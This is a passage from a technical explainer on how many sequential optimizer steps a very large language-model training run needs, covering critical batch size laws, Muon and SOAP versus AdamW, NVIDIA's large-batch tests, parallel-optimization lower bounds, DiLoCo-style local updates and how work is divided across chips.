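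Schaipp collected four laws for the optimal batch size. For a run of 1e14 tokens, the highest estimate is about 13 times the lowest. One law gives 57 million tokens per batch and Schaipp's own gives 56 million, but both come from the same set of training runs. DeepSeek's law gives about 370 million when Schaipp converts it from compute to tokens, and about 200 million when applied directly to 1e27 FLOP. Bergsma and colleagues' law depends on sequence length and gives 29 million for training sequences of 4,096 tokens.

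A few of the largest runs can change such a fit substantially. Schaipp fitted a simple power law directly to the best batch sizes in the data and got an exponent of 0.584. Leaving out the largest token budgets for each model lowered the exponent to 0.468. At 1e14 tokens, this reduces the estimated best batch size from about 70 million tokens to 22 million.

#### The coefficient in Zhang's law

Zhang and colleagues' law for the critical size appears in two correct versions, which use different units. The paper gives it as 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the amount of data, and Epoch AI quotes it as 17.75 × D^0.47.

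The paper's caption describes D as billions of tokens, which cannot be correct. For 30 billion tokens the paper forecasts a batch of 2,833 sequences, and the formula gives only 113 if D is 30. With D in millions of tokens it gives about 2,900, which matches the forecast apart from rounding. The batch is in sequences of 512 tokens. Converting both quantities to tokens gives

22.91 × 512 × (1/1,000,000)^0.47 = 17.75

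which is Epoch AI's version. At 1e14 tokens it puts the critical size at about 67 million tokens. A reader who trusted the caption would get 2.6 million, about 26 times too small, and would conclude that the run needs 38 million steps.

The paper also gives versions of the law for overheads of 10% and 50%. Batch size should increase with the permitted overhead, but extrapolating the laws to 1e14 tokens gives batches of 73 million tokens at 10%, 67 million at 20% and 52 million at 50%. Rounding in the published exponents is too small to explain this reversed order. The laws describe the small models they came from tolerably well, but the second digit of their estimates is meaningless when extrapolated this far.

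### Step counts for the illustrative run

The following table divides the run's 1e14 tokens by batch sizes that somebody has used, measured or extrapolated.

| Tokens per batch | Basis | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | GPT-3 and Falcon-180B | 25 million |
| 16.8 million | Level reached in OLMo, measured by Merrill and colleagues | 6 million |
| 25 million | AdamW baseline in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* | 4 million |
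| 67 million | Law of Zhang and colleagues, extrapolated | 1.5 million |
| 370 million | DeepSeek's law, as converted by Schaipp | 270,000 |

The batch of 25 million tokens is probably the closest to current practice. NVIDIA used it to train a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens. The illustrative run has a hundred times more text, so it could probably use a larger batch and so need fewer steps. That makes 4 million steps a cautious estimate.

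The estimate of 1.5 million steps extrapolates much further. Zhang and colleagues' largest target run had 25 billion tokens and 1.2 billion parameters. The illustrative run has 4,000 times as many tokens and 1,400 times as many active parameters, and unlike their models it is a mixture of experts. If the exponent beyond their data were 0.42 or 0.52 instead of 0.47, the critical batch size would be about 45 million or 100 million tokens. Other studies narrow the gap only a little. *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (Shuai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used up to 300 billion tokens and models of at most 2.6 billion parameters. DeepSeek's fit used runs of at most 3e20 FLOP, about 3 million times smaller than the illustrative run.

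Results from other groups suggest that Zhang and colleagues' law underestimates the critical size. For 10.4 billion tokens, the law gives 0.9 million. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), which used a different optimization method, found that every batch up to 2 million tokens was below the critical size at that scale. For a trillion tokens, the law gives 7.8 million, a third of the batch in NVIDIA's baseline, though that baseline had sudden jumps in its loss and so may have been above its critical size. Merrill and colleagues' figure of 16.8 million for OLMo is about three times what the law gives for 500 billion tokens. If the law is also too low by a factor of three at 1e14 tokens, the critical size would be 200 million and the run would need about 500,000 steps.

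The OLMo measurements also give the strongest reason to doubt a figure that large. In both models the critical size stopped rising partway through training, but a law in which it grows with the amount of text requires it to keep rising late in a run. Merrill and colleagues could not say whether their measurements were compatible with such a law. If the critical size stops near 17 million tokens however much text a run uses, the illustrative run needs 6 million steps. The researchers' test may have underestimated the critical size, because it gave each larger batch only 2 billion tokens to recover from the change, and they acknowledged that a longer trial might have allowed larger batches. Resuming a late checkpoint of a much longer run at 50 or 100 million tokens per batch could settle this, but no developer has published such a test.

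How fast the batch can grow matters more for larger runs than for this one. Epoch AI calculated that, with its own assumption about batch growth, a three-month run begins to leave chips idle at around 2e28 FLOP. With Zhang and colleagues' growth rate, the threshold is about 3e30 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph named larger batches as one of the main ways past the limits they found, along with wider and shallower models. Epoch AI suspects that the leading laboratories have their own unpublished critical batch laws.

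At the critical size of 67 million tokens per batch, the illustrative run would take 139 days of arithmetic instead of 116, because by Zhang and colleagues' definition a run at that size needs 20% more tokens to reach the same loss. It would have 1.8 million steps, each with 6.7 seconds of arithmetic on the illustrative cluster, compared with 25 million steps of 0.4 seconds at 4 million tokens per batch. If a cluster can complete a step in less than 0.4 seconds, the 25 million steps don't slow the run, and the larger batch would only add 23 days.

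## Ways to need fewer sequential steps

A run needs Smin steps even with an unlimited batch, and several times more at a practical batch size. To reduce the number of steps without wasting text, a developer has to lower Smin or raise the critical batch size, both of which depend on the optimizer. A more radical option is to start each step before all the work in the previous one is finished.

### How AdamW, Muon and SOAP differ

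AdamW scales the change to each weight separately. For every weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and it moves the weight in proportion to

m / (√v + c)

where c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as far as weights with large ones. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and developers usually do the same with the other two optimizers.

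A language model's weights come in matrices, and a gradient matrix usually contains a few strong patterns that involve many weights at once. Scaling one entry at a time ignores these patterns. Muon works on the whole matrix instead. It keeps a running average M of the gradient matrix, which mathematicians can always split into M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the patterns and Σ lists their strengths. Muon moves the weights in proportion to

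UVᵀ

Muon keeps the patterns in the update and sets all their strengths to 1. If three patterns have strengths 100, 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the weights a thousand times further along the first than along the last, while Muon moves them equally far along all three. Computing the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a short series of matrix multiplications.

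SOAP keeps running averages of two further matrices, which record how the gradient's rows vary together and how its columns do. From these it works out a rotation for each side of the gradient matrix, Q₁ and Q₂. It rotates the gradient, applies AdamW's scaling rule, and rotates the result back:

Q₁ · Adam(Q₁ᵀ M Q₂) · Q₂ᵀ

After the rotation, each strong pattern lies along a single entry, so scaling individual entries scales whole patterns. SOAP is based on an older optimizer, Shampoo, which uses the same two matrices differently. NVIDIA's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* shows that the three matrix methods are closely related, since SOAP and Shampoo both reduce to UVᵀ if running averages are removed and Adam's rule is simplified to taking signs. The methods differ more in memory use, with SOAP needing much more than AdamW and Muon needing less.

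### Why matrix methods tolerate larger batches

A simplified problem best explains how accounting for curvature can reduce the number of steps. The loss is a valley with curvature 1 across it and 0.01 along it. Gradient descent has to keep its step size small enough for the steep direction. With a step size of 1, it removes the error across the valley immediately but only 1% of the remaining error along it per step, so 37% is left after 100 steps. Newton's method divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature there, which removes both errors in one step but also makes the noise along the valley 100 times larger.

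With small batches, a run has many steps and noisy gradients, so amplifying the noise does much more harm than moving slowly along the valley. With large batches, it has few steps and little noise, so Newton's method does better. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) proved in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* that the ranking can reverse in this way even when each method has its best learning rate and momentum (the running average of past gradients). Muon and SOAP differ from Newton's method, but they also increase movement along weak directions.

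Rare facts are a more concrete example of a weak direction. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small model that stores question-answer pairs, some common and some rare. With exact gradients and clean labels, gradient descent learned each pair at a speed proportional to its frequency, so the rare pairs limited the overall speed. Muon learned all the pairs at the same speed. The number of steps to reach a loss of x grew as 1/x for gradient descent but only as the logarithm of 1/x for Muon. This comparison is with plain gradient descent, though, and AdamW already corrects some of the imbalance.

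Experiments on small language models agree with the theory. For *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), Essential AI trained 500-million-parameter models at 13 batch sizes from 128,000 to 16 million tokens. Muon reached the same loss sooner than AdamW for any given amount of hardware. In further tests on larger models, the ratio of AdamW's token count to Muon's did not shrink as the batch grew, even beyond the critical size. To reach a loss of 3.2, models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters each needed about 2 billion more tokens with AdamW than with Muon. At a fixed batch size, training on fewer tokens takes proportionally fewer steps. It also takes less arithmetic, so the run is shorter whether chips or steps set the limit.

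SOAP's early results showed a larger reduction in steps. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) quotes the SOAP inventors' figure of about 40% fewer steps than AdamW, for models of 360 to 660 million parameters trained with batches of 256,000 tokens.

Muon also has a critical batch size. In *Muon*, Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) trained a 54-million-parameter model to a fixed target. It needed 35,000 steps with batches of half a million tokens, 18,000 with 2 million and 12,000 with 8 million. The largest batch was 16 times the size of the smallest but cut the steps by a factor of only 2.9, so training used 5.5 times as many tokens.

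No single matrix method is best at every batch size, either. Dang and colleagues tuned five optimizers separately at four batch sizes, training on about 1.7 billion tokens each time. SOAP had the lowest loss from 128,000 up to 1 million tokens per batch, but at 2 million it fell to third, behind Shampoo and Muon. They also tested more than 200 rules for adjusting Muon's settings to a new batch size and found none that worked best everywhere. A developer who moves to a much larger batch therefore has to retune, and the tuning runs take chips from the main run.

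In a further experiment, Dang and colleagues raised the batch size 16-fold partway through training, but kept making small-batch updates in the steepest 768 of about 85 million directions. This removed between 35% and 59.5% of the extra loss caused by the larger batch in most of their tests, while doing the same in 768 random directions removed at most 3%. The method doesn't reduce the number of sequential steps, because the small-batch updates in those few directions still have to be made one after another. But the result suggests that an optimizer that handled a tiny number of steep directions better could use a much larger batch.

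### NVIDIA's tests at up to 100 million tokens per batch

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, from July 2026, is the largest published test of these ideas. NVIDIA's researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter dense model and three mixture-of-experts models, two with about 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) and one with 72 billion (8 billion active), on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. The baseline batch was 25 million tokens (3,072 sequences of 8,192 tokens), and the larger batches were two, three and four times that size.

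Most of the large-batch runs used batch warm-up, in which the batch started at 256 sequences (about 2 million tokens) and doubled at fixed intervals until it reached its target. The learning rate rose with the square root of the batch size, which keeps the random part of each update about the same size.

NVIDIA published benchmark scores for one of the models with 3 billion active parameters after it had trained on 3 trillion tokens. The column headings give the optimizer and the number of tokens per batch, and the scores are percentages.

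| Benchmark | AdamW, 25 million | Muon, 25 million | Muon, 50 million | Muon, 75 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, harder questions | 54.5 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 55.6 |
| Coding, average of four tests | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics, average of two tests | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 |
| Commonsense and reading, average of four tests | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 82.6 |

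Tripling the batch size did little harm here. Muon at 75 million tokens matched or beat AdamW at 25 million on everything except coding, where it was 0.3 points behind. The scores do not support the researchers' claim that Muon "continues to improve as batch size scales". Muon's MMLU-Pro score fell with each increase in batch size, and its mathematics score was highest at the smallest batch.

The model with 8 billion active parameters gave a more mixed result after a trillion tokens. Muon at 50 million tokens per batch had a lower loss than AdamW at 25 million, without AdamW's sudden jumps. The Muon model scored 4.5 points higher on coding but 3.3 points lower on mathematics. Since the optimizer and the batch size changed together, the test cannot separate their effects. Training in 8 bits instead of 16, with the same optimizer and batch size, gave a slightly higher loss but better scores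 on most benchmarks, so larger batches seem compatible with faster 8-bit arithmetic.

The 100-million-token runs are weaker evidence because NVIDIA ran them on only one architecture, without the gradual increase in batch size, and published training losses but no benchmark scores. SOAP, with a modified way of estimating its two matrices, did slightly better than Muon.

In NVIDIA's longest runs, of 3 trillion tokens, larger batches tended to end with a higher loss than smaller ones, and NVIDIA notes that this happens especially as runs get longer. The illustrative run is 33 times longer, and at the baseline batch it would take 4 million steps rather than about 120,000. The small penalty could keep growing with the length of the run and become large, or the critical batch size could grow with the amount of training text and keep the penalty small. Runs of 3 trillion tokens are too short to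 show which would happen.

The comparison may also have been unfair to AdamW. When the researchers doubled its batch to 50 million tokens over a trillion tokens of training, the gradual increase that had helped Muon did not help AdamW. But they had not retuned AdamW's averaging periods or its constant c for the larger batch, which they leave for future work.

With 100 million tokens per batch instead of 25 million, the illustrative run would need 1 million steps instead of 4 million. Each step would contain 10 seconds of arithmetic on the illustrative cluster instead of 2.5, so the larger batch would shorten the run only if the cluster cannot finish a 25-million-token step in 2.5 seconds.

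#### SOAP and out-of-date statistics

NVIDIA's engineers had to fix SOAP to make it work at this scale. To save time, the standard implementation recalculates the rotations only about every ten steps, and it leaves out the newest gradient when it does. On a 621-million-parameter model with batches of 12.5 million tokens, the loss oscillated and then settled. On the 8-billion-parameter model, training diverged. Recalculating the rotations at every step, with the newest gradient included, fixed the problem.

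Large batches make this kind of delay riskier because each step moves the weights further, so statistics from ten steps ago come from a more distant part of the loss surface than they would in a small-batch run.

### How much of the batch each expert receives

In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the weights never receive the full batch. If the router sends each token to k of a layer's N experts and spreads the tokens evenly,

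tokens per expert = batch size × k / N

DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token, so each expert receives 3.1% of the batch. In a batch of 100 million tokens, that is about 3.1 million, less than GPT-3's entire batch. NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter model uses 6 of 512 experts for each token, so each expert receives 1.2%, or about 590,000 tokens in a batch of 50 million.

Experts often hold more than 90% of a mixture-of-experts model's weights, and each expert usually processes only some of the tokens in a batch. Most of the model's weights can therefore still have quite noisy gradients at a batch size far above the critical size for a dense model, and a larger batch would keep improving those gradients. The attention layers, the router and any experts that every token uses receive the whole batch. NVIDIA's researchers conclude that raising the batch size mainly strains these shared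 weights, and that large mixture-of-experts runs need an optimizer that handles them well.

The illustrative run's estimated critical batch size of 67 million tokens relies on a law that Zhang and colleagues derived from dense models. The law still describes the limit for a mixture of experts if the shared weights behave like a dense model, but the true critical size is larger if the experts' noise matters more. With 8 of 256 experts active for each token, the whole batch would have to contain 2.1 billion tokens for a single expert to receive 67 million per step, and the run would then have fewer than 50,000 steps. That would be a poor plan, because the shared weights would gain almost nothing from the extra tokens.

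### What Muon may cost

Muon's momentum setting affects how much a larger batch helps. The setting, β, determines how many recent gradients Muon averages, roughly 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95. Averaging over past steps removes noise much as a larger batch does, so with high momentum the batch has less left to remove. Sato, Naganuma and Iiduka (2025), in *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer*, derived a lower limit on Muon's critical batch size that is proportional to

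(1 − β)(1 + √2·β)² / (1 − λ)²

where λ sets how strongly the optimizer shrinks the weights. They define the critical size as the batch that reaches a given precision with the fewest gradient calculations. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly halves the expression, and raising λ from 0 to 0.1 increases it by 23%. The other factors in the limit, such as the variance of the gradient, are unknown for a real run, so the formula gives a direction and no number of tokens. Lower momentum might also make each step less effective, in which case a larger critical size would not bring a shorter run.

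A more serious doubt concerns what happens after pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 30 to 600 million parameters with either Muon or AdamW on up to 154 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each model, training it briefly on a narrower task, and measured how well it learned the task and how much it forgot. They did nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs.

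Muon always gave a lower pretraining loss than AdamW, but its models kept their lead after fine-tuning only up to a certain amount of pretraining text. Beyond that, the AdamW models learned more for the same amount of forgetting, even with Muon's pretraining settings chosen for the best result after fine-tuning. On a mathematics dataset, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for the 30-million-parameter models but at only 10 for the 600-million-parameter ones.

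The illustrative run uses 59 tokens per active parameter, which would put it well past the crossover if the trend held at its size. But its model is about 2,800 times larger than the largest they tested, and they did not study reinforcement learning, which now makes up most of post-training. They suggest that, with plenty of data, models trained with Muon leave a smaller margin between the right answer and the spread of wrong ones, so further training changes their predictions more easily. If that holds for frontier models, a developer would have to weigh Muon's faster pretraining against slower or worse post-training. NVIDIA's benchmark scores do not test this, since they compare the two optimizers without such a fine-tuning stage.

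### Whether theory sets a minimum number of steps

A better optimizer lowers the number of steps, but there may be a minimum that no optimizer can go below. Mathematicians have studied a version of this problem since the 1990s. In their model, an algorithm tries to minimise a function using only its value and gradient at points the algorithm chooses. In each round it can evaluate many points, but it must choose them all before it gets any of the results. An optimizer step is a round that evaluates only one point, the current weights. A lower bound on rounds is therefore stronger than one on steps, because it also covers methods that evaluate many sets of weights in parallel.

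Arkadi Nemirovski gave the basic argument in 1994. Take N hidden directions v₁ to v_N, all perpendicular to one another, in a space with d dimensions, and let the function be

f(x) = the largest of (vᵢ · x − iγ), for i from 1 to N

where γ is a small number. The gradient at any point is whichever direction gives the largest value there, so each answer reveals one direction. In a space with very many dimensions, a point chosen without knowledge of a direction is almost exactly perpendicular to it, and this remains true for millions of guesses at once. With γ slightly larger than the tiny leftover overlap, the lowest-numbered undiscovered direction always beats the later ones. A round can then reveal only one new direction, however many questions it contains. An algorithm that has not found all N directions stays about 1/√N above the minimum, so an error of x takes on the order of 1/x² rounds.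 Gradient descent achieves the same rate with one question per round.

The argument works only while N is small enough that the γ terms don't outweigh the rest. Nemirovski had measured distance by the largest coordinate. Balkanski and Singer (2018), who did not know of his result, used ordinary distance in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*. They showed that parallel questions bring no improvement for up to about d^(1/3) rounds, even if the number of questions per round is any fixed power of d. They note that a bound published the same year by Woodworth and colleagues contains a term that depends on the number of questions, while theirs does not. Diakonikolas and Guzmán (2018), in *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization*, covered more ways of measuring distance and more kinds of function. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly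 Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, raised the limit to about √d rounds by adding a second function that hides the directions except near the centre. They also showed that parallel methods beat gradient descent beyond √d rounds.

All of these results assume a convex function, one shaped like a single bowl, possibly with sharp creases. A neural network's loss is not convex. *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) relaxes the assumption to functions that become convex when a bowl of fixed curvature is added, and requires finding only a point where the surface is nearly flat. Asking questions in parallel still did not help when the number of dimensions was high enough. In one dimension, asking 1,023 questions per round divided the line more finely and cut the number of rounds to about a tenth.

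These theorems don't give a minimum number of sequential steps for training a language model. They show that every algorithm does badly on some function, and the functions in the proofs are built so that an algorithm can find their useful directions only one at a time. Nobody has shown that a language model's loss has this property, and the success of Muon suggests that real losses have structure a good method can exploit. The theorems also assume that the algorithm can't look inside the function, whereas a developer knows the network's design and has all the text.

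The theorem of Bubeck and colleagues also covers far fewer rounds than the illustrative run's estimated step count. For a function with as many dimensions (d) as the run has active parameters, 1.7 trillion, it covers only about 2,000 rounds. √d is 1.3 million, close to the step count, but it leaves out the constants and logarithms that make the theorem's range much smaller. The error the theorem guarantees also does not translate into a language model's loss.

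Measurements give a more useful minimum number of steps, though each minimum applies to only one method. If the illustrative run can use batches of 67 million tokens with 20% extra text, as the law of Zhang and colleagues implies, then the steps-versus-data curve gives an Smin of about 300,000 steps. That figure is at least as uncertain as the law, and a better optimizer would lower it.

### Updates that do not wait

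Developers can also let chips start the next batch without the newest weights. In asynchronous training, groups of chips compute gradients at their own pace, and the program applies each gradient when it arrives, even though the weights have changed since that group began. According to *LACCO* (2026), this hides communication delays and removes the wait for the slowest machine.

Whether asynchronous updates save steps depends on how much harm the old gradients do. Suppose eight groups start at staggered times and each takes two seconds per gradient. The weights then change every quarter of a second, but each gradient was computed on weights from seven updates earlier. On the simple valley described above, gradient descent with gradients that old needs a step size about 9.6 times smaller, or the error across the valley grows instead of shrinking. Making eight times as many updates then gains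 nothing, because each is less than an eighth as large. When noise rather than steepness limits the step size, old gradients do less harm, but then the developer could have used a larger batch instead. Asynchronous updates therefore reduce waiting time but save few or no sequential steps, and they can make training unstable, as out-of-date statistics did with SOAP.

### Local updates and rare synchronisation

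Local-update methods avoid stale gradients but let the copies of the model drift apart. The best known is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each group of chips takes hundreds of ordinary optimizer steps on its own share of the text. The groups then average their total changes to the model, apply the average to a common copy, and start again from that copy. In the original experiments, eight groups that communicated 500 times less often than usual matched ordinary training on models of up to 400 million parameters.

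DiLoCo lets groups of chips communicate less often. With 500 local steps between exchanges, the illustrative run's 4 million steps would need 8,000 exchanges among the groups. The 4 million local steps would still have to run one after another, and the chips within each group would still have to add up their gradients at every step. Each step could be shorter because it involves fewer chips, but the number of steps would fall only if the groups' combined batch could grow. In 2025, Zachary Charles and colleagues at Google reported that DiLoCo's best batch size is larger than that of ordinary training, though they tested models far smaller than the illustrative one.

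Later versions mostly try to shorten the remaining wait at each exchange. *LACCO*, from November 2026, overlaps the whole exchange with the next round of local training and, according to its developers, does so without using old information. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact average with an approximate one, so that a failed exchange does less damage. It mixes the previous round's weights during training, so the chips wait only while the newest changes are mixed. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) lets the run continue when only some of the groups have reported, which protects it against slow or broken machines. These designs suit groups of chips with slow links between them, such as clusters in different cities, because a single cluster with fast links has less waiting to remove. Their drawback is that the copies disagree between exchanges, and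 *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* warns that ignoring a failed exchange risks instability.

### Training parts separately and merging them

Merging separately trained models shortens the chain of steps. In 2024, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta demonstrated this with a method called Branch-Train-MiX. They made several copies of a finished 7-billion-parameter model and trained each on a different kind of text, such as code or mathematics, with no communication between them. They then turned parts of the copies into the experts of a single mixture-of-experts model, averaged the other weights, and briefly trained the result to teach it which expert should handle which token.

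Suppose the illustrative run did the first half of its 4 million steps normally and split the second half among eight branches, each with an eighth of the remaining text and the same batch size as before. The branches would run at the same time and take 250,000 steps each, so the run would have 2.25 million sequential steps, plus those of the final joint stage. Each branch would have an eighth of the chips, so the arithmetic would take as long as before. The run would finish sooner only if the minimum time per step had been limiting its speed.

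Training the branches separately can reduce the model's quality. Until the merge, a branch that learns mathematics cannot build on what another has learned from code, and the joint stage has to repair any conflicts between them. The first half of the run, when the model learns what all the branches need, still has to be sequential. Splitting earlier would save more steps but leave the branches with less in common, and a test on a 7-billion-parameter model cannot show how early a trillion-parameter model could be split without losing too much quality.

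## Spreading one step over more chips

With 25 million tokens per batch, each step of the illustrative run takes 2.5 seconds of arithmetic if all 100,000 accelerators sustain 40% of their peak speed. Whether they can depends on how the developer divides the step among them. As a cluster grows, each chip's share of the arithmetic shrinks faster than the data it must receive, so beyond some number of chips, they spend most of their time waiting for data. That number is the size of the largest efficient cluster for the run.

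### Four ways to divide a step

Data parallelism divides the batch among copies of the model, and the all-reduce sums their gradients once per step. Every copy must receive a gradient for every weight, however little text it processed, so total traffic grows in proportion to the number of copies.

Tensor parallelism splits weight matrices into blocks held by different chips. Each chip computes part of the output, and the chips must combine their parts before the calculation can continue. They do this after every one or two matrix multiplications, so they communicate more often than with the other methods. Epoch AI notes that developers therefore use tensor parallelism only over the fastest links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink.

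Pipeline parallelism is the assembly line of layers, along which groups of chips pass each token's vector (the list of numbers that represents it) and then pass gradients back. It sends little data, but groups late in the chain have nothing to do at first, and early groups have to wait for the backward pass to reach them. Developers reduce this idle time, called the pipeline bubble, by cutting the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the layers. With n groups and m microbatches, a simple schedule leaves each group idle for this share of the time:

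(n − 1) / (n − 1 + m)

With 100 groups, the chips are idle half the time with 100 microbatches and 9% of the time with 1,000. A newer schedule removes this idle time with only 199 microbatches, or 2n − 1 for n groups. Earlier layers need only the gradients for a layer's inputs, so chips can put off computing the gradients for the weights until they would otherwise be idle. This schedule uses about twice as much memory as one that interleaves layers to reduce idle time.

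Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts layer on different chips, so each token's vector has to travel to the chip that holds its expert and then on to the next layer.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that these four methods are the only ones. A single matrix multiplication can be split along the batch or along either dimension of the weight matrix. Any further division has to give different chips different multiplications, which belong either to different layers or to different experts. Developers also split long sequences among chips, which works like data parallelism with extra communication for attention.

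The table gives the total data that all the chips receive in one step when a developer divides the work into n parts by one method. P is the total number of parameters, b is the batch size in tokens and L is the number of layers. Each layer contains two large weight matrices with dimensions d₁ and d₂, where d₁ is the length of a token's vector.

| Method | Divides | Sends | Numbers received per step |
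|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Batch | Gradients, once per step | 2P(n − 1) |
| Tensor | Weight matrices | Partial results, at every layer | about 8bL√(d₁d₂n), for large n |
| Pipeline | Layers | Token vectors, between groups | 2bd₁(n − 1) |
| Expert | Experts | Token vectors, at every layer | 2bd₁(L − 1)(n − 1)/n |

The expert row assumes that each token uses one expert per layer. Its traffic hardly grows with n, because each token needs to be sent to another chip only once per layer, however many chips there are. The same transfer can also move the token to its next pipeline group, so the two methods can share their traffic.

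### Why developers combine the methods

When a training run combines several ways of dividing the work, the number of chips is the product of the number of parts in each, but the traffic is roughly the sum of what each one adds. Dividing the work moderately in several ways therefore uses many chips with little traffic. Falcon-180B trained on 4,096 GPUs, using 64 copies of the model, each split into 8 groups of layers, with each group's matrices split into 8 blocks.

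If the illustrative run's 1.7 trillion parameters belong to a dense model in which d₂ is four times d₁, then d₁ is about 46,000 and d₂ about 184,000. At 4 million tokens per batch on 100,000 chips, the table's formulas give the traffic below. The last column below assumes 16-bit numbers and a link of 800 gigabits per second for each chip, the speed NVIDIA gives for its GB300 systems outside the rack.

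| Division of the work | Numbers received by all chips | Time on the links, per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 copies | 3.4e17 | 68 seconds |
| 100,000 matrix blocks | 9.3e16 | 19 seconds |
| 100 pipeline groups × 125 copies × 8 matrix blocks | 1.3e15 | 0.26 seconds |

The arithmetic in the same step takes 0.4 seconds, so only the combination could finish its communication while the arithmetic runs. Using copies alone would also be impossible because the weights take up 3.4 terabytes in 16 bits and a GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory. Pipeline parallelism alone cannot use all the chips either, because a model with 100 layers can be split into at most 100 groups.

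As a cluster grows, the chips send the least data if the work is divided using more of every method together. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that the numbers of copies and of pipeline groups should each grow as the fourth root of the cluster size, and the number of matrix blocks as its square root. A cluster 16 times larger would have twice as many copies, twice as many pipeline groups and four times as many matrix blocks.

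Links in a real cluster differ in speed. A GB300 rack connects 72 GPUs with links of 1.8 terabytes per second each, compared with 0.1 terabytes per second in each direction outside the rack. Matrix blocks and experts create traffic at every layer, which NVIDIA keeps inside the rack, sending mainly gradients between racks. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out such racks, also tries to place all the chips that share a layer's experts in one rack. It warns that the exchange among them can otherwise quickly take up most of the step's time.

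### How much arithmetic each byte needs

A single chip also spends time waiting, because it can calculate much faster than its memory can supply numbers. Arithmetic intensity is the number of multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP) per byte of data moved. In 8-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA's H100 can do 1e15 multiply-adds per second, and its memory can move 3.35e12 bytes per second. The H100 therefore needs to do at least about 299 multiply-adds per byte, or its arithmetic units are idle some of the time.

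Multiplying a matrix of M × K numbers by one of K × N takes M × K × N multiply-adds. The chip has to read both matrices and write a result of M × N numbers, so with 8-bit numbers

arithmetic intensity = 1 / (1/M + 1/N + 1/K)

If all three sides are equal, the intensity is a third of the side, and the H100 needs matrices of about 900 on a side to run at full speed. At 450 on a side, the memory can keep the chip busy only half the time. The shortest side matters most. With weight blocks of 10,000 × 10,000 and only 100 tokens at a time, the intensity is 98, so the chip runs at about a third of its full speed, and larger weight blocks would barely help.

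This is why slicing too finely leaves chips idle. Cutting a cube-shaped calculation in half along each side makes eight pieces. Each piece has an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data, so its intensity is half that of the original. Large runs have been far from this limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a typical multiplication on one GPU in Falcon-180B's training was 12,288 × 6,144 × 2,048 and took about a millisecond. Its intensity would be about 1,400 multiply-adds per number moved.

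The same calculation applies to the links between chips, but these are much slower than memory, so the pieces have to be much larger. For a given amount of arithmetic per chip, traffic is lowest when each chip's piece is a cube. A developer can seldom arrange that, because removing the pipeline bubble requires many microbatches, which makes the token side of each piece much shorter than the other two.

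### The largest efficient cluster

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph turn this reasoning into a formula for the largest number of chips that a run can keep busy:

N = b × P / (4 × L × E × d′² × b′)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the illustrative run on H100 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| N | Units of hardware (here, nodes of eight GPUs) | to be found |
| b | Batch size in tokens | 4 million or 25 million |
| P | Total parameters, including all experts | 1.7 trillion |
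| L | Layers | 100 |
| E | Experts per layer, with each token using one | 1 (dense) |
| d′ | Shortest side of a weight block that a node can handle without waiting for the network | 26,400 |
| b′ | Fewest tokens a node can multiply by that block at once without waiting for its memory | 591 |

The formula multiplies the largest useful number of parts in each method. Each layer gets its own pipeline group, which makes L groups, each expert gets its own node, and each matrix divides into d₁ × d₂ / d′² blocks. Each copy needs about 2L microbatches to remove the pipeline bubble, and each microbatch needs b′ tokens per expert, so the batch is large enough for b / (2 × L × E × b′) copies. Multiplying these numbers and substituting P = 2 × L × E × d₁ × d₂ gives the formula.

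The values of d′ and b′ come from the hardware. For each microbatch, a node does 6 × d′² × b′ multiply-adds and receives about 8 × d′ × b′ numbers over the network. If C is the node's speed in multiply-adds per second and B the numbers it can receive per second, the two take equally long when

d′ = 4C / 3B

An H100 node does 3.96e15 multiply-adds per second in 16 bits and receives 2e11 numbers per second, which gives 26,400. The node must also read and rewrite each weight's running gradient total once per microbatch. Its memory can move 6.7e12 numbers per second in each direction, and dividing C by that rate gives 591 tokens.

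At 4 million tokens per batch, the illustrative run can keep about 41,000 nodes busy (100 pipeline groups × about 34 copies × about 12 matrix blocks). N counts nodes of eight GPUs each, so this is about 330,000 GPUs, enough to use the whole illustrative cluster. At 25 million tokens per batch, the limit is about 2 million GPUs.

The illustrative accelerators are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them do the work of about 250,000 H100s. By this measure, the cluster is slightly below the limit even at the smaller batch size.

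Dividing a step's arithmetic by the speed of the largest efficient cluster gives the shortest step that still keeps the chips busy:

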